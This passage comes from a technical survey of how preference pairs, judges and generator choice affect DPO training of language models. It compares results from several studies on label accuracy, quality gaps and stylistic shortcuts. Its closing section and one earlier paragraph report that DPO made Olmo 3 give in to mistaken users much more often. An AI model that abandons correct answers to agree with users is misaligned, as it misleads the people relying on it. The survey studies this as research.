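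The checklist's failure is weak evidence against detailed criteria in general. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model than the judge, wrote the questions, and the judge had to base its score on how many of them a response satisfied. Ivison and colleagues found the opposite tendency in UltraFeedback, where averaging separate scores worked better than using a single overall score.

He and colleagues also report that the scoring methods largely ranked the same responses as better. A three-point spread is surprising if few labels changed. They suspect that reading two responses at once overloads the judge.

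Pair selection may also explain part of it. A judge that gives each response a whole-number score often gives similar responses the same score, and a tied pair has no chosen response. The methods that score two responses together do so in both orders and average the scores. This produces half points and breaks some ties, so more pairs of nearly equal quality can enter the data.

The same explanation would fit another of their results. Averaging five scores per response should reduce the judge's random errors, but the student trained on those averages was 1.9 points worse than one trained on a single score per response.

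A judge's accuracy on RewardBench did not predict its usefulness either. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.3 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 84.0, but Llama's judgments produced a student 1.4 points better. Replacing Llama with Qwen 2.5 72B, which scored 82.3, changed the student's average by only 0.03 points. Pan and colleagues, however, found that a version of the same reward model produced a better student than a language-model judge did, using the same student model.

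### Different responses with the same judge

He and colleagues then kept Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and varied which of the scored responses went into the pairs.

| Property of the pair | Best setting | Alternative | Advantage of the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen response | 8 or 9 | 6 or lower | 9.35 |
| Gap | 2 or 3 | 1 | 1.29 |
| Gap | 2 or 3 | 4 or more | 5.42 |
| Source | One on-policy, one off-policy | Both off-policy | 1.38 |
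| Source | One on-policy, one off-policy | Both on-policy | 2.56 |

The chosen response's score has the largest effect in the table, and the gap can't explain this because it had the same distribution in each group. But the comparison is extreme. The student's own responses averaged 6.69, so in the lowest group it learned to prefer answers worse than its usual ones.

The prompts probably differed as well. If all the responses to a prompt scored 8 or 9, that prompt could not supply a pair to the lowest group, so the lowest group contains more of the prompts that models answer badly. Some of those prompts may be too vague or too hard for the student to learn much from.

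These gains also depended on judging. He and colleagues had the judge score more responses than they needed and kept the pairs with the right scores, rather than using stronger generators. A poor judge could not have identified those pairs. A team could fairly attribute the 9.35-point gain to better responses or to more judging.

### Adding the improvements one by one

In a final experiment, He and colleagues combined their best settings step by step, with 14,000 pairs each time. The last two columns show the gain separately for the three benchmarks that a language model grades (MT-Bench, WildBench and ArenaHard) and the two with mostly checkable answers (LiveBench and a suite called Eurus).

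| Step | Average | Gain | Gain, graded by a model | Gain, checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 34.03 | – | – | – |
| DPO on ordinary pairs | 40.37 | 6.34 | 10.3 | 0.4 |
| Judge scores one response at a time | 42.15 | 1.78 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Moderate gaps | 42.60 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chosen responses with high scores | 43.96 | 1.36 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| On-policy and off-policy mixed | 44.61 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
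| Prompts whose responses get similar scores | 45.68 | 1.07 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

The change in judging added 1.78 points, the three changes to the response pairs together added 2.46, and the change of prompts added 1.07. High scores for the chosen response added 9.35 points in the earlier comparison but only 1.36 here, because they are now compared with an ordinary mixture rather than the worst group.

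How much of the improvement is credited to judging and how much to responses depends on the order of the steps, as in the invented grid. The team changed the judging first, when there was most room for improvement. The later steps also used the new scores to determine which gaps counted as moderate and which responses counted as good. If the team had selected responses with the old scores and changed the judging last, the two shares could have been quite different.

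Most of the improvement after the first round of DPO is on benchmarks graded by a language model, which rose by 7.6 points on average. The two benchmarks with checkable answers rose by 1.9 points. If the judge and the grader rate the same kind of answer highly, that could explain part of this difference.

### Designs that cross part of the grid

Lee and colleagues tested all four combinations of two related properties: whether the chosen answer was right and whether the rejected answer was right. They built pairs for each combination from the same 3,500 mathematics problems, using responses written by one 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter student's scores on science and engineering questions after DPO.

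| | Rejected answer wrong | Rejected answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer right | 57.26 | 56.72 |
| Chosen answer wrong | 57.09 | 56.63 |

Making the rejected answer wrong instead of right raised scores by 0.5 points on average, while making the chosen answer right instead of wrong raised them by 0.1. Both effects are small, but they conflict with the claim by Pan and colleagues that the chosen response matters most. On mathematics, the four scores ranged from 71.9 to 73.0, compared with about 71.1 before training. Training on pairs with a right chosen answer and a wrong rejected one gave the highest score, and training on pairs with two wrong answers gave the lowest.

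If labels are judged by the final answer, switching from preferring right answers over wrong ones to preferring wrong over right reverses every label. The switch lowered the score on the science questions by only 0.6 points, and both versions improved the student at mathematics. If the two versions contained the same pairs, their first updates were exact opposites, so they can't both have helped by teaching the student which answers are right. Either the benefit came from something else in the training, or chance variation in these benchmark scores is about as large as the effects.

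*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* covers three corners of a different grid. Its researchers used the prompts from an Olmo 2 preference dataset and compared these sets of pairs:

- **Many generators with a judge.** This is the original dataset, which raised a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model's average by 4.8 points.
- **One fixed pair of generators with the size rule.** The same model lost 0.1 points, averaged over several generator pairs.
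- **Many generators without a judge.** The researchers sorted nine generators into three tiers by their benchmark scores and always preferred the response from the higher tier. Across four other students, this added 0.6 points on average compared with fixed pairs, and three of the four improved.

The third set still performed well below the judged data, even though it used roughly the same generators as the original. Judging seems to have helped a lot, but the judge both picked the responses and ordered them. Having a judge order responses from a fixed pair of generators would isolate the effect of ordering, but this comparison didn't include that condition. Geng and colleagues tested that combination by having GPT-4o relabel the Qwen pairs and found no gain, though they used a different student and different prompts.

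### The results side by side

The table lists the main interventions and their effects, in points on each study's own benchmark average. The two *Olmo 3* rows come from the development runs described earlier.

| Study | What changed | What stayed fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 team | Judge, five models | Prompts and candidate responses | 0.7 between best and worst |
| Geng and colleagues | GPT-4o's labels for the size rule's | Prompts and pairs | −0.5 |
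| Geng and colleagues | Every label reversed | Prompts and pairs | −1.1 |
| He and colleagues | Scoring method, six versions | Prompts, judge, number of pairs | 3.1 between best and worst |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B for a reward model | Prompts and candidate responses | +1.4 |
| He and colleagues | Chosen responses scored 8 or 9, not 6 or lower | Judge, distribution of gaps | +9.35 |
| He and colleagues | Gaps of 2 or 3, not 4 or more | Judge, number of pairs | +5.4 |
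| He and colleagues | Mixed pairs, not on-policy only | Judge, distribution of gaps | +2.6 |
| *Olmo 3* | Newer generators and newer judge | Starting model | −0.1 |
| *Olmo 3* | Worse rejected responses | Starting model, judge | +2.0 |
| *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Many generators, not one pair | Prompts, no judge | +0.6 |

Changes to the responses generally had larger effects than changes to the labels, but they were also larger changes. If a new judge lowers the error rate from 20% to 15%, the benefit, by the arithmetic for random flips, is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many pairs, which might barely show in a benchmark average. Selecting responses scored 8 or 9 instead of responses scored 6 or lower moves the data across most of the range that the generators produced. When researchers changed labels on a similar scale, by flipping 40% of them, DPO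 lost most of its benefit in several experiments.

The comparison therefore suggests only that a team with a capable judge will probably gain little from a slightly better one, and can gain more by changing which responses go into its pairs. It doesn't show that labels matter less in general, or that a team with a poor judge should spend its money on responses.

Nearly all of these studies also leave out cost. The relabelling test comes closest to a cost comparison, since the size rule is free and GPT-4o's labels for a dataset of that size probably cost several thousand dollars. The more expensive labels did not improve the average.

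An average can also hide changes that users would notice. In the Olmo 3 development runs, judged pairs and size-rule pairs gave almost the same average. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model inappropriately sided with users less often after training only on the judged pairs than after training only on the size-rule pairs. With the full preference data, the rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The two kinds of pairs differ in both their responses and their labels, so the judge may not be the reason for the lower rate with judged pairs.

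## Absolute quality or difference: why two sets of results disagree

Pan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3 with DPO, as did Geng and colleagues. The two groups drew opposite lessons, but their best datasets raised this student to almost the same score on AlpacaEval 2. Pan and colleagues used the responses that a reward model rated highest among several sources, and the student rose from 12.7 to 36.5. Geng and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen response. That model scores only 17.8 itself, but the student rose from 12.2 to 36.1.

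The quality of the chosen responses evidently did not cap the trained model's performance there. The comparison is rough, though, because the run with Qwen's responses used at least 100,000 prompts, while the other used 41,633. Its result is also the best of five seeds, while the other is an average of three.

### How the experiments differ

| | Pan and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
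| Measure of quality | One reward model's scores | The generator's benchmark average, and GPT-4o's scores from 1 to 5 |
| Source of responses | Several datasets and models, mixed | One generator for each side of the pair, from the same family |
| Label | Higher reward score | Larger model |
| Range of chosen responses | Mean rewards from −6.59 to −0.93 on UltraFeedback | Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters |
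| Headline result | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
| DPO settings | The same for every dataset | Tuned for each dataset |

The choice of benchmark explains a good deal of the disagreement. In the five-tier UltraFeedback runs, the chosen response mattered far more than the rejected one on AlpacaEval 2. The gap was much smaller on the average of the other four benchmarks, where changing the chosen response moved the score by 2.9 points and changing the rejected one moved it by 2.2.

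AlpacaEval 2 was also the most sensitive benchmark in Geng and colleagues' results, where it counts for one-eleventh of the average. Their three small-model datasets raised scores on it by 3.6, 12.7 and 23.9 points, and raised the average of the other ten benchmarks by 1.9, 3.0 and 4.4 points.

Both designs also let quality and gap vary together. When Pan and colleagues kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen response, the average gap grew from 3.6 to 7.6 points of reward. In two of their other datasets, the pairs with better responses have the smaller gap. Pairs of a best and a high-reward response differ by only 2.3 points, while pairs of a low-reward and a worst response differ by 3.6. Training on the pairs with better responses gave a score 7.8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, but only 0.7 points higher on the average of the other four benchmarks.

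To test how much the chosen generator matters within a single model family, Geng and colleagues compared the best dataset for each one. The 72B model could be paired with six smaller models, but the 1.5B model with only one, which may partly explain the 1.5B model's weak result. The plateau among stronger generators is more striking given this difference, because their best datasets were picked from more candidates.

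Both studies used DPO, but their training settings differed substantially. Geng and colleagues divided each response's log-probability by its length and set β to 5 or 10. For a 700-token response, this equals an ordinary β of about 0.007 or 0.014, compared with 0.1 for Pan and colleagues, so the pull toward the reference model was much weaker. However, in the runs with 21 Qwen pairings, Geng and colleagues also used learning rates five to ten times lower and made one pass through the data instead of two. Tuning each dataset separately may also have reduced some differences, since a dataset that does damage at one learning rate can look harmless at a lower one.

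### The formula contains a ratio

The idea of a ceiling fits one special case of Pan and colleagues' formula, in which the trained model copies the chosen distribution. In general, the outcome depends on the ratio of the chosen distribution to the rejected one, raised to the power 1/β.

In the earlier example with three responses, C made up 20% of the reference model's responses, 50% of the chosen ones and 20% of the rejected ones. At β = 0.5, the formula squares the ratios for A, B and C, which gives 0.16, 1 and 6.25. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.08, 0.30 and 1.25, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.05, 0.18 and 0.77. The trained model therefore writes C 77% of the time, although C is half of the chosen responses.

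The same formula also allows a model to learn from chosen responses that are worse than its own. Suppose C is the best response and A the worst, and β is 1:

| Response | Reference model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen ÷ rejected | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.32 |

SFT on the chosen responses would cut the share of C from 20% to 10%. DPO raises it to 32%, because C is even rarer among the rejected responses than among the chosen ones. Geng and colleagues report this pattern, and it follows from the other team's theorem.

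Pan and colleagues also prove that the formula's solution minimizes the trained model's divergence from the chosen distribution, minus its divergence from the rejected distribution, plus β times its divergence from the reference model. Divergence here means Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The chosen and rejected terms have equal weight, so any advantage for chosen responses has to come from what the two distributions look like in real data. The argument that good chosen responses contain few bad ones depends on the data in this way, and it may hold for some datasets and fail for others.

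### Testing a compromise

Both findings may hold within limits. The quality of the chosen responses might matter only until they are about as good as the student's own, and the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses might matter only until the chosen one is clearly better. Scores on chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 might keep rising as the chosen responses improve beyond the student's level.

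Some of the best support comes from Pan and colleagues themselves. Four of their UltraFeedback datasets have similar gaps but very different chosen responses:

| Mean score of chosen responses | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before DPO | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| −5.15 | 3.5 | 24.3 | 61.9 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
| −4.90 | 3.6 | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
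| −2.98 | 3.5 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 76.9 | 81.2 |
| −0.93 | 4.0 | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 80.8 |

Raising quality from about −5 to −2.98 added 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and at least 3 on MMLU. A further increase of about the same size, to −0.93, added 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and nothing on the other three benchmarks. This looks much like the plateau that Geng and colleagues found. The rows come from two experiments with different mixtures of responses, so small differences between them mean little. For example, the rows at −5.15 and −4.90 are almost identical in quality and gap, yet they differ by 2.7 points on IFEval.

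It is harder to tell whether the plateau starts at the student's own level, partly because that level depends on the task. SFT can serve as a rough test of whether responses are above that level, since Geng and colleagues found that it helped only when a stronger model had written them. SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses greatly raised the student's AlpacaEval 2 score but slightly lowered its MMLU and IFEval scores. Those responses were probably much better than the student's own as chat answers, but no better in other ways.

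The small effect of the gap in Pan and colleagues' experiments also fits. If their reward model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 1.3 points higher than another wins 79% of comparisons, and one that scores 3.5 points higher wins 97%. The better response may have been clear enough even in the UltraFeedback pairs with the narrowest gaps.

*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of pairing several answers to one prompt. Both used the best answer as the chosen response, but one rejected the worst answer and the other a random one. According to Pan and colleagues, the two did about equally well on several tasks. Yet the score gaps between chosen and rejected answers must have been quite different. With 16 answers whose scores follow a bell curve, the best is on average 3.5 standard deviations above the worst and 1.9 above a random other answer.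 The compromise predicts a tie if both gaps are clear.

It does not predict that a gap can be too wide. Pan and colleagues count *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) among the studies that favor moderate gaps. The best results in AIR (He and colleagues) also came from moderate gaps. But rejecting the worst response worked best in the UltraFeedback tiers and helped in the Olmo 3 development runs. The best gap probably depends on what the worst responses are like. A response that repeats itself until it hits the length limit is easy to tell apart from a good one, and a model can learn little from it beyond avoiding such repetition.

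The claim about chat benchmarks has mixed support. In the Olmo 3 runs, newer generators and a newer judge raised AlpacaEval 2 but not the overall average, as the compromise would predict. But Geng and colleagues' student scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 after training on Qwen's responses (36.1) than after training on the original Tülu 3 data (32.8), even though GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the Tülu 3 data higher. Both versions averaged 66.1 on the other ten benchmarks, so the weak dataset's small overall lead comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2, where better responses should have helped most.

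Length may be part of the reason. Qwen's rejected responses averaged 777 tokens and its chosen ones 709, while in the Tülu 3 data both averaged about 440. The Qwen pairs therefore favored the shorter response on average, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. No experiment has tested this explanation.

### Stronger generators for reasoning

Results on reasoning data suggest that the benefit of very good chosen responses may not be limited to chat. In *Decomposing the Delta*, taking chosen responses from stronger models helped Nemotron-8B with science and programming but hardly with mathematics. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to wider gaps in quality between the chosen responses and the rejected ones, which all came from s1-3B. They measured the gaps by having a language model rate every response from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The table gives the gap for one of these, whether each step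 follows from the last. It also gives the scores of the models that wrote the chosen responses on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems in mathematics, physics and engineering.

| Chosen generator | Gap in step coherence | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 18.5 | 51.4 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 34.8 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-4B | 1.77 | 56.5 | 55.9 |
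| Nemotron-8B (the student) | 2.01 | 61.0 | 55.6 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 55.0 | 65.9 |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 60.4 | 63.2 |

The gap more than doubles over the first four rows and then stops growing, so any further improvement with the two largest generators must have another cause. Neither generator beats the student on AIME, but both are well ahead of it on TheoremQA. The student may have improved outside mathematics because these models reason better there, even though all the training problems were mathematical. If so, the quality of the chosen responses still matters above the student's own level, and not only for chat.

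Lee and colleagues also selected individual pairs by how much the two responses differed in a given quality, with s1-32B generating the chosen responses. Training on only the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps raised scores by as much as 2.0 points on easier mathematics and 2.3 on harder problems. Selecting by step coherence worked most consistently, although the qualities overlap a lot. Of the top 1,000 pairs for step coherence, 87% were also in the top 1,000 for coherence of the overall strategy.

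Selecting pairs with wide rating gaps also selects chosen responses with high ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, a gap of 3 is possible only when the chosen response scores at least 4. Good results from training on these pairs therefore don't show that the gap alone was responsible.

### Why narrow gaps do badly

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the score gap between the two responses and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The wider the gap, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2. With narrow gaps, training was slower and the model was worse at separating chosen from rejected responses.

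They also tested absolute quality alone, using 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same high score and 2,000 in which both had the same low score. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Student | Before DPO | Both responses good | Both responses bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

Pang and colleagues see a slight benefit from higher quality, but the results for the two student models go in opposite directions, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. One would also expect a null result from the DPO formula. If chance alone decides which of two equally good responses is labeled as chosen, the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, so the ratio between the two distributions is 1 everywhere. The test therefore can't show whether absolute quality matters when the chosen response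 is better than the rejected one.

Pairs with narrow gaps may still be useful for SFT. When the team ran DPO on most of UltraFeedback and then SFT on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with the narrowest gaps, Llama scored 14.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4 for ordinary DPO on all the data. It scored lower than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark (16.6 against 20.4). Moving about half of the data from DPO to SFT reduced the AlpacaEval 2 score to 3.8, close to its starting score, and SFT on all the chosen responses reduced it to 0.3. For Llama, the standard UltraFeedback set is therefore much like the weak data of Geng and colleagues, because SFT on the chosen responses hurts the model while DPO on the pairs improves it.

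Narrow gaps also bring more wrong labels under the size rule, which may be the most important reason the two teams disagree about them. As two generators get closer in ability, the smaller one writes the better response more often, and the rule mislabels each of those pairs. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, every label was correct by the reward model's standard, however close the responses were.

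For a rough estimate, suppose the size rule was right on the 80.5% of Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs where GPT-4o agreed with it and wrong on the rest, and that quality differences within pairs follow a bell curve. The average gap is then 0.86 standard deviations. Halving it would raise the share of wrong labels from 19.5% to 33%. If these errors act like random flips, the student would need 3.4 times as many pairs to learn the same amount. Part of the apparent effect of the gap in the 21 Qwen pairings could therefore come from label accuracy.

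Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel only the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, whose gap was already past the point where results levelled off. Relabelling pairs with a smaller gap, such as the 72B and 32B pairs that made the student worse, would be more informative. If careful labels made those pairs improve the student, a team with two similar generators could pay for a judge instead of looking for a weaker model.

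## When the label can be guessed from which model wrote the response

Training on fixed pairs can fail even when the chosen responses are good and most labels are right. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any feature that distinguishes the two models' writing also distinguishes chosen from rejected responses. The student can then lower its DPO loss by copying features of the chosen responses, such as length or frequent headings, without learning what makes an answer better.

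Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's optimum suits fixed pairs particularly well. Its independence assumption holds because no judge compares the two responses before they go into the data. According to the formula, the trained model favors whatever appears more often in the chosen generator's responses than in the rejected generator's, whether that is a correct answer or an emoji.

### How well one habit predicts the label

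Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues put a number on this shortcut in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as headings. Someone who sees only this feature could guess that the response with headings is the chosen one, and toss a coin if both responses have headings or neither does. If the chosen generator uses headings in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected generator in a smaller share $p_r$, the guess is right with probability

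$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_c - p_r).$$

Suppose the shares are 80% and 30%:

- Only the chosen response has headings in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and the guess is right.
- Only the rejected response has them in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of pairs, and the guess is wrong.
- In the other 38%, the coin is right half the time, which adds 19%.

The total is 75%. If the rejected generator uses headings more often, the best guess is the response without headings, and the formula is the same with the difference reversed.

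A student is exposed to many such habits at once. If five independent habits each predicted the chosen response 75% of the time, a majority vote among them would be right in 90% of pairs.

A feature can also help identify which generator wrote a response even when both generators use it equally often across the whole dataset. Suppose the chosen generator uses headings in 80% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its chat answers, while the rejected generator uses them in 30% and 80% respectively. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, each generator uses headings 55% of the time, so headings alone don't predict the label. But a student that can tell mathematics from chat can use headings to guess the label correctly 75% of the time.

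More data doesn't remove the shortcut. Random label errors cancel out over many pairs, but the typical differences between two generators' responses remain no matter how many responses are collected.

### Why a varied pool can weaken the clue

If different generators write the chosen response in different pairs, the formula uses the average difference. Suppose one generator uses headings in 80% of its responses and another in 30%, and a judge prefers the first generator's response in 60% of pairs for reasons unrelated to headings. The chosen response is then 50 points more likely than the rejected one to have headings in those pairs, and 50 points less likely in the rest. The average difference is 10 points, so headings predict the label only 55% of the time. Two generators can therefore be enough to make headings a weak predictor of the label, as long as each generator's responses are sometimes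 rejected.

Curci and colleagues prove that the clue disappears completely if the judge decides only on qualities the developer wants, such as correctness, and those qualities are unrelated to the habit across the pool of generators. The sources must also vary within every subject, or the student can use a different clue for each subject.

These are strong assumptions. Better models may write longer answers on average, and judges may prefer them for their length, so a varied pool can still teach a student to write longer answers. But in the judged dataset that Curci and colleagues used, the chosen response was longer in only 55% of pairs.

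### Fixed pairs against a judged pool

The developers of Olmo 2 built that dataset for their 1-billion-parameter model. Curci and colleagues kept its prompts and replaced its responses with fixed pairs, labelled by the size rule. They trained six chat models on each version for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs. The table shows the change in average score across seven benchmarks.

| Student | Judged pool | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B |
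|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |

The fixed pairs did worse than the judged pool for every student and lowered three students' scores. Four of the students also trained on data from four other pairs of generators. Over all 20 runs, fixed pairs added 0.4 points on average, while the judged pool added 2.5. Only two runs did better than the judged pool, both with Mistral 7B, which had gained little from that pool.

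The prompts had been written for another model, the SFT version of Olmo 2 1B, so the team repeated the test on that model using four benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen response longer | Change in average |
|---|---|---|
| Judged pool | 55% | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | +0.46 |
| Olmo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | −0.53 |
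| Olmo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | −0.88 |

The five fixed pairs lowered the score by 0.14 points on average. Length differences alone can't be the reason, because the Olmo 2 pairs had almost none and still did badly.

To look for other clues, the researchers recorded 11 style features of responses to GSM8K problems, such as bold text, bullet points and the marker before the final answer, but not length. They then used a simple classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It ranked a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one of the Olmo 2 pairs, where chance is 50%, and 100% of the time for another pair that they picked as an extreme case.

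The classifier shows that a shortcut existed, but not that the students used it. As evidence that they did, Curci and colleagues cite the training records. Students trained on fixed pairs learned to rank the chosen response above the rejected one about 27% more reliably than students trained on the judged pool, but they improved less on benchmarks. This would be expected if they had learned to recognize which model wrote each response. However, the judged pairs may be harder to rank, either because the two responses are closer in quality or because the judge made random errors that no student could predict.

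### More generators without a judge

Curci and colleagues then tested whether variety alone would help, using the nine generators in three tiers described earlier. They assigned generators to tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and the coding test MBPP, and drew each pair's responses from two randomly chosen tiers. They also tried a smaller pool of seven of the eight models from their fixed pairs.

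| Student | Fixed pairs, average | Seven generators | Nine generators | Judged pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using nine generators closed a little over a quarter of the gap between fixed pairs and the judged pool. A partial improvement makes sense because the top tier still wrote only chosen responses and the bottom tier only rejected ones, while the three models in the middle wrote both. Any habit common to the stronger models therefore still helped predict the label.

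The whole improvement came from IFEval, where nine generators beat fixed pairs by 1.3 to 9.2 points. On the other six benchmarks, the nine generators added an average of 0.1 points and fixed pairs added 0.2. The tiers may explain this, because the team had sorted the generators into them partly by IFEval score. The chosen responses therefore probably followed instructions much better than the rejected ones, which would help on IFEval even if variety had no effect.

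### Why fixed pairs had worked before

These results conflict with those for Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 7B, where fixed pairs worked as well as judged data. The theorem by Geng and colleagues assumes that the teachers' errors are random, while Curci and colleagues argue that they can be systematic across the whole dataset. But Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B must have had systematic patterns too, and the Tülu student still gained 6.2 points.

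The closest comparison is with *Olmo 3*, because its size-rule pairs also came from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. They raised a 7-billion-parameter development model by 5.7 points, about as much as the best judged pairs did. Olmo 2 1B gained only 0.67 points from the same two generators. A bad choice of generators therefore can't be the whole explanation, and several other things differed:

- **The student.** The earlier successes came from SFT models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The students of that size in the later study were released chat models, which may have had less left to gain. Geng and colleagues got only 0.6 points from weak pairs with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.
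- **The learning rate.** Curci and colleagues found that a rate of 10⁻⁶ often did severe damage with fixed pairs, and their best results frequently came at a tenth of that. At such low rates a model changes little, which may be why so many of the gains are close to zero. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on its final preference mix at 10⁻⁶ without trouble.
- **The benchmarks.** AlpacaEval 2 showed the largest gains for Tülu 3 and was not among the later tests. This explains only part of the conflict, because the Tülu student also gained 4.4 points on the other ten benchmarks.

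A small student might also be more likely to take the shortcut, though the results for the chat models give this idea little support. On the same fixed pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, Qwen1.5 7B lost more than Qwen1.5 4B. The argument for the idea is that copying a style is easier than learning to solve harder problems, and that a 1-billion-parameter model may be unable to learn much else from a 32-billion-parameter one.

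The judged pairs in the final *Olmo 3* mix may have helped partly by making the source a less reliable clue.

### The same pairs with two sets of labels

A judge in such a pool corrects labels and also lets weaker generators win sometimes. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) compared two datasets that had the same responses but different labels. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In one dataset, Gemma's response was always the chosen one. In the other, a reward model decided, and it picked Gemma's response about 70% of the time.

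They also built datasets in which a single model wrote both responses. The model answered each prompt five times, and its highest- and lowest-reward answers formed the pair. The table shows length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.

| Preference data | Average reward gap (× 100) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Gemma always over Mistral | 1.0 | 13.3 | 10.3 |
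| Gemma and Mistral, reward model decides | 2.0 | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Both responses from Mistral | 2.1 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Both responses from Gemma | 1.7 | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Both responses from the student | 2.8 and 4.2 | 22.4 | 22.8 |

For Llama 3.2, changing about 30% of the labels turned a loss of 3.8 points into a gain of 5.9. Random errors in 30% of the labels would have left the average update pointing in the right direction, at 40% of its strength. But these errors all favored Gemma, and the student ended up worse than it started. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, however, the same student did slightly better when Gemma's response was always chosen (14.9 against 13.6). Llama 2 did worse with those labels on all three chat benchmarks.

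The students did pick up Gemma's style when its responses were always chosen. For example, Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and the students used more after training. Huang and Goyal also had a language model name the three most obvious differences between Llama 3.2's answers before and after training. With the reward model's labels, 34% of these differences were improvements in relevant qualities such as helpfulness, compared with 23% when Gemma was always chosen.

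Geng and colleagues had run a similar test and found no benefit from replacing the size rule's labels with GPT-4o's. Their generators were two sizes of Qwen 2.5, which probably write much more alike than Gemma and Mistral do. If so, correcting the labels matters more when the two generators write in different styles.

Huang and Goyal suggest choosing pairs that differ in quality but in little else. Their score for a pair is

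$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{e + d + 1},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward, $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $d$ is the difference in the log-probabilities that the student assigns to them. Across their datasets, the average score had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone.

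They then used the score to pick pairs from several answers per generator, still taking one response from Gemma and one from Mistral. This raised Llama 3.2 from 20.0 to 24.5 and Llama 2 from 14.1 to 16.8. Some of that gain comes from having more answers to choose from, since the reward gap also widened. Similar responses still need to differ in quality to be useful. When they dropped the reward from the score and used the student's own responses, Llama 2 reached 14.8, compared with 22.4 for the complete score.

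### A habit that nobody could see in the data

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues describe a habit that, unlike those so far, isn't visible in the text. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model could answer, then challenged each right answer with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagreed. They measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 such challenges.

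The SFT version of Olmo 3 7B gave in to mistaken users 12% of the time, and the DPO version did so 32% of the time. Yet the preference data contains no example of a model giving in to a mistaken user. Only 4% of the pairs come from multi-turn conversations, and a user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. In those 11, both responses make the correction, and the chosen one is the better answer.

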